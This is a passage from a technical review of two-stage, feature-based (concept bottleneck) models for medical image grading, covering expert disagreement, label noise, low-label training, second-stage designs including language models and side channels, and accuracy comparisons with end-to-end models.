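Soft labels can also make models worse where people agree. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that if experts persistently disagree, the spread of their labels is a better estimate of the truth than any single vote. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) tested soft labels on Arabic social-media comments that several people had labelled as sexist or not. They brought the models closer to the annotators on contested comments but further from them on unanimous ones, and the models treated more comments as contested than the annotators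 did. If images behave the same way, a model trained on soft labels might give an uncertain score to a feature that every pathologist can see.

### Disputing a score on which experts differ

Suppose GleasonXAI marks part of a sample as poorly formed glands, but the pathologist thinks they are individual glands cut at an awkward angle. Replacing the score changes that area from pattern 4 to pattern 3, and if it was the only pattern 4 in the sample, the overall grade drops from 7 to 6. Most disagreements about the grade in the annotations were also between neighbouring patterns. The pathologist may be right, but the annotators' kappa for poorly formed glands was 0.53, so a colleague might well agree with the model's score, which reflects the opinions of many pathologists. The correction may replace one defensible opinion with another, and nobody can tell from the image alone whether the new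 grade is better.

The feature scores still help here, because the pathologist can see which glands are in dispute and ask a colleague to look at them. Showing the probabilities would help more, since a prediction of 55% for poorly formed glands and 40% for individual glands suggests that experts would disagree.

Agreement between clinicians depends on the feature and on their training and equipment. In *Influence of Atopic Dermatitis on the Dermoscopic Phenotype*, which concerns skin reactions seen through a dermatoscope (a handheld magnifier with its own light), kappa ranged from 0.55 to 0.89 depending on the feature and the group of patients. In *Optical performance of handheld dermatoscopes in visualizing polarization-dependent structures*, 20 raters from 12 countries judged how clearly they could see features in 61 skin lesions. Agreement between their numerical ratings was moderate,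 with an intraclass correlation of 0.45, where 1 is perfect. When the same person rated the same structure through two of the devices, one device was rated higher in 80% of comparisons and the other in under 4%. A clinician may therefore label a feature "absent" only because the device showed it poorly.

Training graders together can improve their agreement. In *Intergrader Agreement on Qualitative and Quantitative Assessment of Diabetic Retinopathy Severity*, pairs of graders compared 50 eyes and met weekly with a senior specialist to settle their differences. After eight meetings, their kappa on the international retinopathy scale was 0.91, but their measurements of how much of the retina had lost its blood supply still agreed only moderately, with an intraclass correlation of 0.49. Joint training can thus help a team build a consistent reference standard for some features, though clinicians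 outside the team may still disagree with a model trained on it.

### What wrong labels do to a two-stage model

Some labels are wrong. In *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park, Mun and colleagues (2025) measured the effect by randomly flipping feature labels for photographs of 200 bird species, each described by 112 features. With correct labels, the model named the right species 74.3% of the time. This fell to 50.4% with 20% of the labels flipped and to 4.0% with 40% flipped. Wrong species labels did far less harm.

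About a quarter of the features accounted for most of the damage. With 20% of the labels flipped, the model scored these features correctly 66% of the time, compared with 99% for the rest. For 189 of the 200 species, the five features that most influenced the decision were all in this group.

Labelling errors can easily make the labels for a rare feature unreliable. If 5 of 100 birds have a red crown and 10% of the labels flip, about 14 birds will be labelled "red crown", but only four or five of them will have one.

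Correcting the feature scores afterwards did not fully repair the model. When Park and colleagues replaced every score with the true value, the model trained on 40% wrong labels reached 53.1%, below the 74.3% that the clean model reached without corrections. The wrong labels had also distorted the weights that the second stage gives to each feature.

These numbers won't carry over directly to medicine, because clinicians don't make mistakes at random and few medical tasks have 200 categories. On Park and colleagues' second dataset, of animal photographs, performance fell only about four points when 20% of labels were flipped. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025) offers a partial remedy, a different training penalty with which even 40% random flips had little effect in some cases. Neither paper tested disagreement like the pathologists',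 which is concentrated on particular features.

### Cheaper labels

GleasonXAI needed three pathologists to label every image, which few projects can manage. For the DeepMind and Moorfields system, developers outlined only part of each scan. Others have tried extracting labels from existing radiology reports or generating them with vision-language models (programs trained on images and text together). Several teams have recently tried training with feature labels for only a few images, or for none.

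Nahiduzzaman, Bab-Hadiashar and colleagues (2025), in *Weakly Supervised Concept Learning with Class-Level Priors for Interpretable Medical Diagnosis*, trained a model without labelling the features in each image. The model learns from the diagnosis of each training image and a table of how often each feature occurs with each diagnosis. For example, 97% of melanomas in one dataset had an atypical pigment network, an irregular mesh of brown lines. An expert could fill in such a table in one sitting.

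Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Label-Efficient Interpretable Medical Image Diagnosis via Semi-supervised Hypergraph Concept Bottleneck Model*, labelled a tenth of their images and used software to estimate the labels of the others by averaging those of the most similar labelled images. Their main dataset was 671 ultrasound scans of placentas that may have grown too deeply into the womb, with 45 features and three levels of severity.

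| Images | Feature labels | Feature scores | Overall grade or diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells (Nahiduzzaman and colleagues) | None, against all | F1 79.0, against 88.8 | F1 95.2, against 96.1 |
| Skin lesions (Nahiduzzaman and colleagues) | None, against all | F1 69.0, against 75.4 | F1 45.2, against 77.1 |
| Placenta ultrasound (Yang, Xiao and colleagues) | 10%, against all | AUC 0.64, against 0.71 | Accuracy 76.9%, against 79.9% |

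On skin lesions, the diagnosis score fell by 32 points when the feature scores fell by six. Nahiduzzaman and colleagues attribute this to the small dataset (200 images) and to poor scores for two features that help identify melanoma, one of them the atypical pigment network. With an alternative second stage, which checks one feature at a time and can avoid unreliable ones, the diagnosis score fell only from 90.0 to 87.5.

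*Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (Ma and Gilhuijs, 2026) combined the two approaches on breast x-rays and lung scans, using feature labels for some patients and frequency tables for the others. With labels for 10% of patients, the model's average feature AUC for breast masses was 0.741, compared with 0.619 for a standard two-stage model given the same labels. The average was 0.787 compared with 0.650 for calcium deposits in the breast, and 0.642 compared with 0.597 for lung nodules. The model's diagnoses were about as accurate as an end-to-end model's.

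Most of the gain came from the second stage's starting weights, which Ma and Gilhuijs set from the tables instead of at random:

weight = logit P(malignant | feature present) − logit P(malignant | feature absent)

The logit of a probability p is log(p / (1 − p)). If 80% of masses with spiky edges are malignant and 30% of the others are, the weight is the difference between the two logits, 1.39 − (−0.85), or about 2.2. A high score for spiky edges therefore pushes the diagnosis towards cancer from the start. Training the network to diagnose correctly also raises the spiky-edge score in malignant cases.

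This can also raise the spiky-edge score for malignant masses with smooth edges. The frequency table has the same weakness because it constrains only the average. If 7 of 10 malignant masses should have spiky edges, a model that gives all ten a score of 0.7 satisfies the table as well as one that picks out the right seven.

A model can get a good AUC for spiky edges by recognising cancer instead. If 70 of 100 malignant masses and 20 of 100 benign ones have spiky edges, a model that recognised cancer perfectly but ignored edges would have an AUC of 0.75 for spiky edges. Part of the rise from 0.619 to 0.741 could therefore come from recognising cancer rather than edges. Computing the AUC separately for malignant and benign masses would show how much.

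The saving in labour is also smaller than "10% of patients" suggests, because Ma and Gilhuijs calculated their best frequency tables from the feature labels of all the training patients. When they used rougher tables based on general radiology knowledge, the average feature AUC for breast masses across the low-label settings fell from 0.716 to 0.681, still well above the standard model's 0.585. They did not report results for individual features, and they warn that rare ones may remain unreliable.

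High feature accuracy can also be misleading. Yang, Xiao and colleagues report that 90% of feature scores were correct on a set of skin photographs when they used all the labels, but the AUC was only 0.62. Most features are absent from most photographs, so a model that always predicted "absent" would be right most of the time. For the placenta scans, the AUC with all the labels was 0.71 for the features and 0.93 for the severity grade. The second stage of their model receives a string of numbers for each feature, not just its score, so the grade can be right even when the displayed feature scores are wrong.

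## Computing the overall grade from the feature scores

The second premise of the transparency argument is that a reader can follow the rule that computes the overall grade from the feature scores. This is easy with a model that adds up AREDS points, but impossible with the placenta model, because its second stage receives numbers that the doctor never sees. Most second stages are one of four kinds.

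| Second stage | How it produces the grade | What a reader can verify |
|---|---|---|
| Published rule | Applies a table or sum that specialists have agreed on | Every step, by hand |
| Small learned model | Multiplies each feature score by a learned weight and adds up the results, or puts the scores through a small neural network | The whole sum, if it is a sum. With a network, only how the grade moves when a score changes |
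| Language model | Takes the features as text, sometimes with a guideline, and generates a diagnosis | The text that went in and the text that came out |
| Hybrid | Combines the feature scores with other information from the image | Only the part that uses the feature scores |

### DeepSeeNet's fixed rule

DeepSeeNet (2018) computes the overall grade with a published rule. Peng and colleagues trained three networks to read each eye. D-Net classifies drusen as small or none, medium, or large, P-Net detects pigmentary abnormalities, and LA-Net detects late AMD. Ordinary code then turns the six readings, three per eye, into a grade. If either eye has late AMD, the grade is 5. Otherwise, the code adds up the AREDS points.

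All three networks use Inception-v3, a standard design with 317 layers and more than 21 million adjustable weights. The team cropped each photograph to a square around the macula and shrank it to 224 by 224 pixels. They began with weights trained on ImageNet, a collection of over 14 million everyday pictures, and then trained every layer on 58,402 AREDS photographs from 4,099 people. Starting from random weights instead lowered the share of correct grades from 67.1% to 62.4%, and training only the last two layers lowered it to 43.6%.

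Those shares come from 450 other patients, with one photograph of each eye from the start of the trial. At that visit, 88 retinal specialists had assessed the same patients. The specialists' grades matched the Wisconsin readers' grades for 59.9% of patients (kappa 0.47), and DeepSeeNet's matched for 67.1% (kappa 0.56). The next table gives accuracy per eye for each feature, with kappa in brackets.

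| Feature | Specialists | DeepSeeNet |
|---|---|---|
| Drusen size, three classes | 69.6% (0.52) | 74.2% (0.60) |
| Pigmentary abnormality | 81.3% (0.54) | 89.0% (0.72) |
| Late AMD | 97.3% (0.75) | 96.7% (0.66) |

The accuracy figures for late AMD are misleadingly high because few eyes had it. Only 51 of the 900 did, so answering "no" every time would be right 94.3% of the time. LA-Net found 63% of the affected eyes, while the specialists found 80%. Peng and colleagues attribute the gap to the small number of late AMD photographs in the training set.

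The scoring rule adds no errors, because the same rule produces the reference grade from the Wisconsin readers' feature grades. Whenever DeepSeeNet's grade is wrong, at least one of its six readings is wrong, and a clinician can look for it.

### Right grades from wrong readings

DeepSeeNet makes six readings per patient, three for each eye. If its errors were independent, all three readings for an eye would be right with probability 0.742 × 0.890 × 0.967, or 0.639. All six would be right with probability 0.639², or 0.408, which is about 41% of patients, or 184 of the 450. If any wrong reading made the grade wrong, only those patients would be graded correctly, but DeepSeeNet graded 302 correctly. The same calculation for the specialists gives 30%, but they graded 60% of patients correctly.

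This is partly because many errors don't change the grade. Suppose a patient has small drusen in both eyes, and the network independently misclassifies the drusen in each eye as medium 20% of the time. At least one eye will be wrong in 36% of these patients, but medium drusen earn a point only when both eyes have them, so the grade changes in 4%. Late AMD in one eye also sets the grade to 5 regardless of the drusen and pigment readings.

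Errors also cluster in the same patients. Healthy eyes are easy to grade, but borderline drusen or a poor photograph may cause several wrong readings at once.

| AREDS score | Patients | Specialists correct | DeepSeeNet correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 185 | 83.8% | 90.8% |
| 1 | 79 | 29.1% | 43.0% |
| 2 | 56 | 39.3% | 48.2% |
| 3 | 46 | 26.1% | 34.8% |
| 4 | 33 | 45.5% | 72.7% |
| 5 | 51 | 82.4% | 64.7% |

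DeepSeeNet graded 302 patients correctly, and 168 of them had a score of 0. It was right for only about half of the patients with higher scores, so its 67% accuracy depends heavily on how many patients in the test had a score of 0.

Errors can also cancel out. The 70-year-old patient's left eye gets its only point for large drusen. If DeepSeeNet misclassified those drusen as medium and also detected a pigmentary abnormality that isn't there, the eye would still get one point and the total would still be 3.

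The published figures imply that something like this happened at least once in the test. There were 51 patients with late AMD and 51 affected eyes, so each patient had one affected eye. LA-Net detected 32 of those eyes, but 33 of the patients got the correct grade of 5. The 33rd patient must have got it from a false alarm in the other eye.

The published results don't show how many of the 302 correct grades came from six correct readings. Six correct readings always give the correct grade, so at most 67% of all patients can have had them. If the errors overlapped as little as possible, the share could be as low as 20%. Reporting this share would be easy, and it would be better evidence of whether to trust the readings than the accuracy of the grade is.

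This matters most when a clinician corrects the readings. Suppose the ophthalmologist notices that the 70-year-old's left eye has large drusen and corrects that reading, but misses the false pigment finding. The score rises from 3, which was right, to 4, which is wrong, and the estimated five-year risk goes from 26% to 47%. So even when the grade looks plausible, a clinician still has to check every reading that could change it.

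After 2018, Chen and colleagues tested DeepSeeNet on a harder set of 240 patients, drawn from its original test set with 40 for each score from 0 to 5 so that healthy eyes no longer dominated. The average F1 across the six scores was 0.48. On patients from a study in Singapore, it was 0.39. That rose to 0.52 after the team trained the model further on about 28,000 photographs from the AREDS2 trial.

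### When the rule has to be learned

Breast cancer has no agreed table that turns a mass's shape and edge into a diagnosis, so developers learn the second stage from examples. The simplest kind is a weighted sum:

score = w₁ × feature 1 + w₂ × feature 2 + … + constant

A reader can look up the weights, redo the arithmetic and see how much each feature contributed. Judging whether the weights are sensible takes medical knowledge or more data.

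A weighted sum can't reproduce even the AREDS rule exactly unless the total is rounded. One eye with medium drusen adds no points, which implies a weight of 0, but two such eyes add one point, which implies a weight of 0.5 per eye. If the weights are 0.4 for each eye with medium drusen, 1 for each eye with large drusen, and 1 for each eye with a pigmentary abnormality, the rounded sum matches the scale from 0 to 4.

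A small neural network can learn such exceptions, but nobody can follow its arithmetic. *Learning a Clinically-Relevant Concept Bottleneck for Lesion Detection in Breast Ultrasound* (Bunnell, Glaser and colleagues, 2024) compares a small network with a weighted sum, which people can follow. The model scores five features of a breast mass as suspicious or not: shape, orientation, margin, echo pattern (how bright the mass looks) and posterior features (how the tissue behind it looks). It was trained on ultrasound images from 693 women, with diagnoses taken from cancer registry records. On the test set, the weighted sum had an AUC of 0.863 and the network 0.865, a small difference that makes sense with only five yes-or-no features to combine.

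On the knee x-rays, Koh and colleagues also found similar accuracy when they replaced a three-layer network with a single weighted layer. But replacing the predicted features with the true ones helped the single layer less, so accuracy before corrections isn't enough to choose between the two.

A readable rule is also of limited use if its inputs are unreadable. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, treat the readability of the rule and of its inputs as separate properties. The two versions of a system in *Predicting risk of late age-related macular degeneration using deep learning* show the difference. Both end in a Cox model, a standard statistical method that weights and adds risk factors to estimate how soon an event will happen. In one version, the inputs are DeepSeeNet's grades for drusen and pigment, to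 which the researchers can add age, smoking and genetics. In the other, they are "deep features", unnamed numbers from inside the network. A doctor could redo the sum for either version, but could compare only the first version's inputs with the photograph.

### Three orders of training

Koh and colleagues compared three ways to train a learned second stage. Here x is the image, c the true features, y the true grade, g the first stage and f the second. L_C is the penalty for wrong feature scores and L_Y the penalty for a wrong grade. Each method minimises the total penalty over all the training images.

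- **Independent:** choose g to minimise L_C(g(x), c), and separately choose f to minimise L_Y(f(c), y).
- **Sequential:** choose g in the same way, then choose f to minimise L_Y(f(g(x)), y).
- **Joint:** choose f and g together to minimise L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ × L_C(g(x), c).

In independent training, f learns to compute the grade from the doctors' feature labels, while in sequential training it learns from the first stage's predictions, including the mistakes. In joint training, errors in the grade also change how the first stage scores the features.

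| Training order | Knee grade, RMSE on a 0 to 3 scale | Bird species, share wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |

Independent training fits the second stage to the true feature values, which are also what a clinician supplies when correcting a score. When Koh and colleagues replaced all ten predicted knee features with the true values, the independent model had the lowest error of the three. But its second stage never learns which predictions are unreliable. In the breast ultrasound model, the feature score for the tissue behind the mass had an AUC of only 0.616, and two radiologists also agreed little on that feature (kappa 0.31). An independently trained second stage would give this score as much weight as a correct score from a radiologist.

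Sequential training can reduce the weight of a feature that the first stage scores inaccurately. But the weights then reflect the first stage's mistakes as well as the disease, so a hospital that improves the first stage should retrain the second.

Joint training did best on the birds, and its feature scores there were as accurate as the others'. The risk is that the first stage will learn less accurate feature scores when they lead to a better grade. The weight λ controls this tradeoff, since training minimizes the grade penalty plus λ times the feature penalty. Suppose one version of a model has a grade penalty of 0.30 and a feature penalty of 0.50, and another has 0.35 and 0.20. With λ = 1 the totals are 0.80 and 0.55, so training favors the second version, which has better feature scores. With λ = 0.01 the totals are 0.305 and 0.352, so training favors the first. At λ = 0 the feature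 penalty has no effect and the model is end-to-end. As λ grows very large, joint training approaches sequential training.

No single value of λ suits every task. Koh and colleagues used λ = 1 for the knees and 0.01 for the birds. When they tried 0.01 on the knees, the feature scores matched the true features less well, and replacing them with the true values made the grades slightly worse. A developer who reports only the accuracy of the grade could miss both problems.

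Developers can add other terms to the joint penalty. *Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models for Trustworthy Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis* (Tonmoy, Che and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty for using evidence from the wrong part of the image, with twice the weight of either the diagnosis penalty or the penalty for 16 features. For example, evidence for shape and margin had to come from the mass itself. The average AUC of the features was 0.771 with this penalty and 0.741 without it, and the AUC of the diagnosis was 0.892 with it and 0.869 without it. The diagnosis results varied by up to 0.04 between rounds of testing, so the gain in diagnosis could partly be luck.

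### Passing on probabilities or decisions

D-Net gives a probability for each drusen size, and DeepSeeNet uses only the most likely size to compute the score. Suppose D-Net gives the 70-year-old's left eye a 55% probability of large drusen and 45% of medium, and the other readings are certain. DeepSeeNet then treats the drusen as large, so the score is 3 and the five-year risk is 26%. If a slightly darker photograph reversed the two percentages, the score would be 2 and the risk 12%.

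Passing on the probabilities would preserve the uncertainty. The code could weight the two risks by their probabilities and report 0.55 × 25.9% + 0.45 × 11.8%, or about 20%. But 20% doesn't appear in the AREDS table, so the ophthalmologist would also need to see the percentages used to calculate it.

A learned second stage can benefit more from probabilities because it can treat 55% and 99% differently. But it can also use information leaked through small variations in a probability, and decisions leave much less room for such leakage.

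Many models pass on the logit of each probability, which has no upper or lower limit. Koh and colleagues' model misidentified the species in 19.9% of the bird photographs with logits and 22.4% with probabilities. But corrections worked better with probabilities, because a user who sees a red crown can enter 1. The logit of 1 is infinite, so Koh and colleagues had to use a high value from the training data instead.

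Bunnell and colleagues found that correcting a wrong feature score can help or hurt the overall grade, depending on the value used. When they replaced wrong scores with the radiologist's reading, using a probability of 0.51, just over the threshold, raised the weighted-sum model's AUC from 0.863 to 0.885. Using 0.99 lowered it to 0.839. On the logit scale, moving a score from 0.10 to 0.99 is about three times as large a change as moving it from 0.10 to 0.51. Bunnell and colleagues suggest that the second stage had been trained on the first stage's predictions, which were rarely so confident.

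So a radiologist who was sure that a mass had a spiky edge would get a better result from this model by entering "barely more likely than not". Few would think to do this. Training the second stage on true features should help, since it would then learn from confident values.

### Language models as the second stage

Language models can choose a diagnosis from written features without any training on the task. *A Two-Step Concept-Based Approach for Enhanced Interpretability and Trust* (Patrício, Teixeira and Neves, 2024) tests this on telling melanoma from ordinary moles. A vision-language model compares a skin photograph with descriptions such as "irregular border" and gives each a similarity score. The descriptions that pass a threshold go into a prompt that asks a language model to choose between mole and melanoma. A doctor can correct a feature by editing the prompt.

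The results depended a great deal on the language model. On PH2, a small set of skin photographs, two models used the same feature descriptions. MMed-Llama3, a medical language model, classified nearly every image as a mole, with a sensitivity of 6% for melanoma and a specificity of 96%. Mistral, a general language model, classified nearly every image as melanoma, with a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity under 1%.

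These descriptions may have been poor, but using correct ones didn't remove the disagreement. Patrício and colleagues first used descriptions from another vision-language model, then replaced them all with the dataset's own labels. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, for three sets of photographs.

| Photographs | MMed-Llama3, predicted features | MMed-Llama3, true features | Mistral, predicted features | Mistral, true features |
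|---|---|---|---|---|
| PH2 | 64.3% | 75.3% | 67.2% | 73.4% |
| Derm7pt | 60.5% | 81.1% | 67.9% | 72.6% |
| HAM10000 | 61.0% | 80.0% | 53.5% | 58.0% |

On HAM10000, two language models given the same correct features scored 22 points apart. Neither followed a rule that a dermatologist could look up, and both were prompted to give only the letter of the answer.

With the best vision-language model, the two language models scored much closer to each other, at 76% to 79% on all three sets. A trained weighted sum on the same features reached 74% to 77%. When the features are good, language models can match a trained second stage without the extra training. These were small models from 2024, and newer ones would probably agree with each other more often. A doctor still could not check the step from features to diagnosis the way one can check a sum.

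*Vision-Language Models Encode Clinical Guidelines for Concept-Based Medical Reasoning* (Harmanani, Long and colleagues, 2026) introduces MedCBR, a system for breast ultrasound and mammograms. A vision model scores features such as "spiculated margin" (a spiky edge). A language model then receives the scores along with a guideline and writes an explanation. The guideline is based on BI-RADS, the standard American system for describing breast images and rating suspicion of cancer. The team had ChatGPT paraphrase the relevant sections instead of using the published text.

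The vision model predicts cancer directly from its internal signals, alongside the feature scores, rather than deriving the diagnosis from those scores and the guideline. The language model receives this prediction with its other inputs, and its instructions begin, "Assuming the diagnosis is correct, explain the implications of these concepts". If a radiologist corrected the margin score, the explanation might change but the vision model's diagnosis would not.

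Harmanani and colleagues tried a strict version in which the diagnosis depended only on the feature scores. Its AUC on ultrasound was 0.918, or 0.920 when they also trained it on guideline-based reports, compared with 0.942 for MedCBR. They preferred MedCBR because it was more accurate, and they argue that diagnosis draws on more than a list of findings.

A radiologist rated the explanations for 20 cases without knowing the true diagnoses. On ultrasound, MedCBR got 95% for interpreting each feature correctly, 98% for combining them sensibly and 86% for the BI-RADS category. Qwen2.5-VL, a general vision-language model that used the image and the guideline without feature scores, got 100%, 100% and 98% on the same measures, although its sensitivity for cancer was 30% and its specificity was zero. The ratings measure whether an explanation agrees with the guideline, and a model can write a sound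 explanation of features that aren't in the image.

In one mammogram, MedCBR wrongly predicted cancer in a benign mass. The language model wrote that the regular shape pointed towards a benign mass but didn't remove the risk. A radiologist would find this argument balanced, even though its conclusion was wrong.

The language model sometimes rejected the vision model's prediction. In a test on bird photographs, for example, the vision model identified a winter wren as a house wren, but the language model found that a hooked bill and red underparts conflicted with the field guide. An explanation step that flags such conflicts could be useful to clinicians, but Harmanani and colleagues don't report how often it catches errors.

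### Second stages that also receive the image

A hybrid keeps the feature scores and adds a second path from the image to the grade. For example, in *Automatic Detection of Abnormalities and Grading of Diabetic Retinopathy*, Andersen, Hubel and colleagues (2022) trained one network to outline seven kinds of abnormality, using 34,075 examples that an expert had marked by hand. They laid the network's outlines in colour over each photograph, and a second network graded the combined picture on the international scale. Its quadratic weighted kappa was 0.90, 6% higher than that of a network given the plain photograph.

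The outlines alone would have been a poor basis for a fixed rule. The first network reported new vessels in 17 of the 46 test photographs and was right about six. New vessels are enough for the most severe grade, so a strict rule would have given the other 11 that grade. The second network can learn to discount a doubtful outline because it also has the photograph. But a clinician who sees a grade of "moderate" can't tell whether it came from the outlined haemorrhages or from something else.

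Hybrids can also use language models. In *VL-MedGuide* (2025), a vision-language model describes the features of a skin lesion, then uses both that description and the original photograph to name the disease.

More often, the extra path is a side channel, a set of unnamed numbers that go to the second stage with the feature scores. Bunnell and colleagues added one such number to their breast ultrasound model. Without corrections, this version had the best AUC of the three, 0.875. Correcting the features to 0.51 left it at 0.875, while the plain weighted sum rose to 0.885. They conclude that the version with the side channel was probably ignoring the named features. The weighted sum, the most readable of the three models, scored highest once a radiologist's readings were available, though the differences are small for a test set of 200 women.

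Debot and Marra propose a direct measure of this problem. They run the model normally, then run it again with the side channel replaced by values that don't depend on the image, and count how often the prediction stays the same. A score of 100% means the model could do without its side channel, and a score of 60% means its prediction changes for four patients in ten. With 1,000 test cases, their formula gives a margin of error of about four points, although they report two. They found that models trained only for accuracy scored poorly, and that adding a penalty for relying on the side channel helped.

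They also point out that a model may use a side channel for something other than missing features. If the second stage is a weighted sum, it can't express a rule like the one for medium drusen, which add a point only when both eyes have them. Even with a complete list of features, the model could use the side channel to supply that point. A simpler second stage can therefore make the model depend more on numbers that nobody can interpret.

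The side channel also complicates corrections. If a radiologist changes "smooth edge" to "spiky edge", the side channel stays the same and may still encode the edge as smooth. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a model with this behavior. Its training randomly switches off the side channel, which pushes the model to rely on the named features where it can. A user can also switch it off after training to get a grade from the named features alone.

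*Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and Laguna, 2026) presents a model in which corrections also change the unnamed numbers in the side channel. The model learns how these numbers tend to vary with each feature. When the radiologist enters "spiky edge", the model shifts the numbers towards the values that usually go with spiky edges. On several tasks with incomplete feature lists, it predicted better than competing models, and corrections remained effective. However, the adjustment is an average over past cases, and the radiologist cannot check whether it suits the current patient.

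## Comparing accuracy with a model that predicts the grade directly

Developers add side channels because they expect a grade that depends only on named features to be less accurate than one predicted directly from the image. The third premise of the transparency argument is that this loss of accuracy is small. It usually is when specialists define the grade by the features. The evidence is more mixed for cancer and other targets that aren't defined by the features, and many published comparisons favour one of the two models.

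### What a fair comparison needs

Both models should be trained on the same images, use networks of similar size, get the same amount of tuning and be tested against the same reference standard. Developers often train several copies of a network from different random starting points and average their predictions. Such an ensemble is usually more accurate than a single copy, so if one model is an ensemble, the other should be too. The result can also depend on which end-to-end model is used for comparison. GleasonXAI did better than one end-to-end model and slightly worse than a stronger one.

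A two-stage model is trained on feature labels that an ordinary end-to-end model doesn't get, so if the two-stage model is more accurate, the extra labels may be the reason. A developer can check by training a third model that predicts the grade directly and also predicts the features as a side task. This model gets the same labels, but its grade doesn't have to depend on the feature scores.

The test should also include images from hospitals that supplied no training data. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models* (2026) compares several end-to-end networks on MRI scans of brain tumours. The network that did best on the validation set (the images used to choose between models) scored 77.6% on an outside collection, 17.8 points below its internal score. Another network scored 95.0%, only 0.3 points below its internal score. In *Acute Stroke Classification Using Asymmetric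 Data Standardization* (2026), programs that distinguished two kinds of stroke did well on their developers' own data, but their macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for each class) was between 58% and 62% at other centres.

### The DeepMind and Moorfields system

In 2018, De Fauw and colleagues built a system that reads optical coherence tomography scans and recommends urgent referral, semi-urgent referral, routine referral or observation only. Its first stage assigns every point in the scan to one of 15 classes, which cover healthy tissue, signs of disease and flaws in the scan. This stage learned from 877 scans in which specialists had outlined tissues. The second stage is a network that reads the first stage's map, and it learned from the maps of 14,884 scans with known referral decisions.

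The team tested the system on 997 other patients. Reviewers had determined the correct referral for each patient from the full medical record, including what doctors learned after the scan, so the correct answer didn't depend on the tissue map. The system got the referral wrong for 55 patients (5.5%). Eight clinicians read the same scans, and the best two got 6.7% and 6.8% wrong. The system never recommended observation for a patient who needed urgent referral.

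For comparison, De Fauw and colleagues trained an end-to-end network on the same 14,884 scans. It used the second stage's design, with a small extra layer that brought it to about the same size. They averaged five copies of this network, and the error rate was also 5.5%.

This is one of the more careful comparisons in the field, but it still gave the two-stage system a slight advantage. That system had segmentation networks in addition to the matched second stage, trained on 877 outlined scans that the end-to-end network did not use, and averaged 25 predictions per scan (five maps, each passed to five networks). The test was also too small to detect a modest difference. The team calculated that any error rate between 3.9% and 7.3% would have been statistically indistinguishable from 5.5%.

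Using the tissue map risked little accuracy because it holds far more information than a short list of findings. It records the location and size of every pocket of fluid, and the second network can use all of that. De Fauw and colleagues warn that the approach may not carry over to diseases whose signs don't fit on a map with one label per point. The map's detail also makes the system less transparent, because a clinician can inspect the map but can't follow how the second network gets from it to a referral.

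### Knees and birds

In 2020, Koh and colleagues tested much shorter lists of features, with ten for 36,369 knee x-rays and 112 for photographs of 200 bird species. Radiologists use the knee features directly when they assign the arthritis grade, so the grade is almost defined by rules.

| Model | Knee grade, RMSE on a 0 to 3 scale | Bird species, share wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Two-stage, independent training | 0.435 | 24.0% |
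| Two-stage, joint training | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| End-to-end | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| End-to-end, with features as a side task | 0.425 | 16.2% |

The joint two-stage model beat the end-to-end model on the knee images, with an RMSE of 0.418 against 0.441. This gap is small, because if every error were exactly one grade, 17.5% of knees would be wrong instead of 19.4%, or about two fewer in a hundred. Most of the gain also seems to come from the feature labels, since the model that predicted the features as a side task reached 0.425. That model's results varied by about 0.01 between training runs, which is more than its gap to the joint model, so passing everything through ten feature scores had no measurable effect on accuracy.

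On the bird task, by contrast, the model that predicted the species from the feature scores alone had a higher error than the end-to-end model. The feature labels helped there as well, since the side-task model had the lowest error of all.

The number of features probably explains part of this. Each bird feature score was right about 97% of the time, but with 112 features that still leaves three or four wrong scores per photograph, and similar species may differ in only a few features. The labels were also crude, because Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same features. If most crows in the data had black wings, every crow was labeled as having black wings, even in photographs where the wings weren't visible.

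### Why features read from a finished model are no substitute

A developer might prefer to keep the end-to-end model and extract the features afterwards, usually with a probe. A probe is a small model that learns to predict a feature from a trained network's internal activations, without changing the network.

Koh and colleagues tried this with linear probes. On the knees, the probes' feature scores had an average RMSE of 0.68, compared with 0.53 for the two-stage models, and their correlation with the radiologists' labels was 0.72 instead of 0.84. On the birds, the probes got 9.3% of features wrong, or about ten per photograph, compared with roughly 3%. This makes sense, because training on the grade alone doesn't require a network to keep bone spurs separate from a narrowed joint if both point to a worse grade. A more flexible probe might recover more, but its accuracy would then depend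 more on what the probe itself had learned.

Even with better probes, the grade still wouldn't depend on their output. If a probe's output includes a bone spur that the radiologist recognises as a flaw in the x-ray, deleting the spur from the output doesn't change the grade. A successful probe also doesn't prove that the network uses the feature, as the robot pictures in *Measuring What Matters* showed.

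### Breast cancer, where the features don't define the answer

The premise is more likely to fail for Bunnell and colleagues' breast ultrasound model, because its five BI-RADS features don't define cancer. Their end-to-end baseline used the same underlying network, first trained to find masses, but predicted cancer without the features.

The result depends on which masses count as found. Bunnell and colleagues judged this by intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the model's outline and the radiologist's outline divided by the total area they cover. Two 100-pixel outlines that share 80 pixels have an IoU of 80/120, or 0.67, which counts as a match at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.75.

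| Model | AUC for cancer, IoU at least 0.5 | AUC for cancer, IoU at least 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| End-to-end baseline | 0.850 | 0.876 |
| Weighted sum of the five features | 0.863 | 0.861 |
| Five features and a side channel | 0.875 | 0.871 |
| Weighted sum, after small corrections | 0.885 | 0.885 |

Bunnell and colleagues point out that all their feature-based models beat the baseline, but this holds only at the looser threshold. At the stricter one, the baseline beat every uncorrected model. The margins of error are about ±0.03, so the results suggest that using five features caused no measurable loss of accuracy on a test set of 200 women, 50 of whom had cancer. Harmanani and colleagues did find a loss of accuracy on breast ultrasound when the diagnosis depended only on the feature scores.

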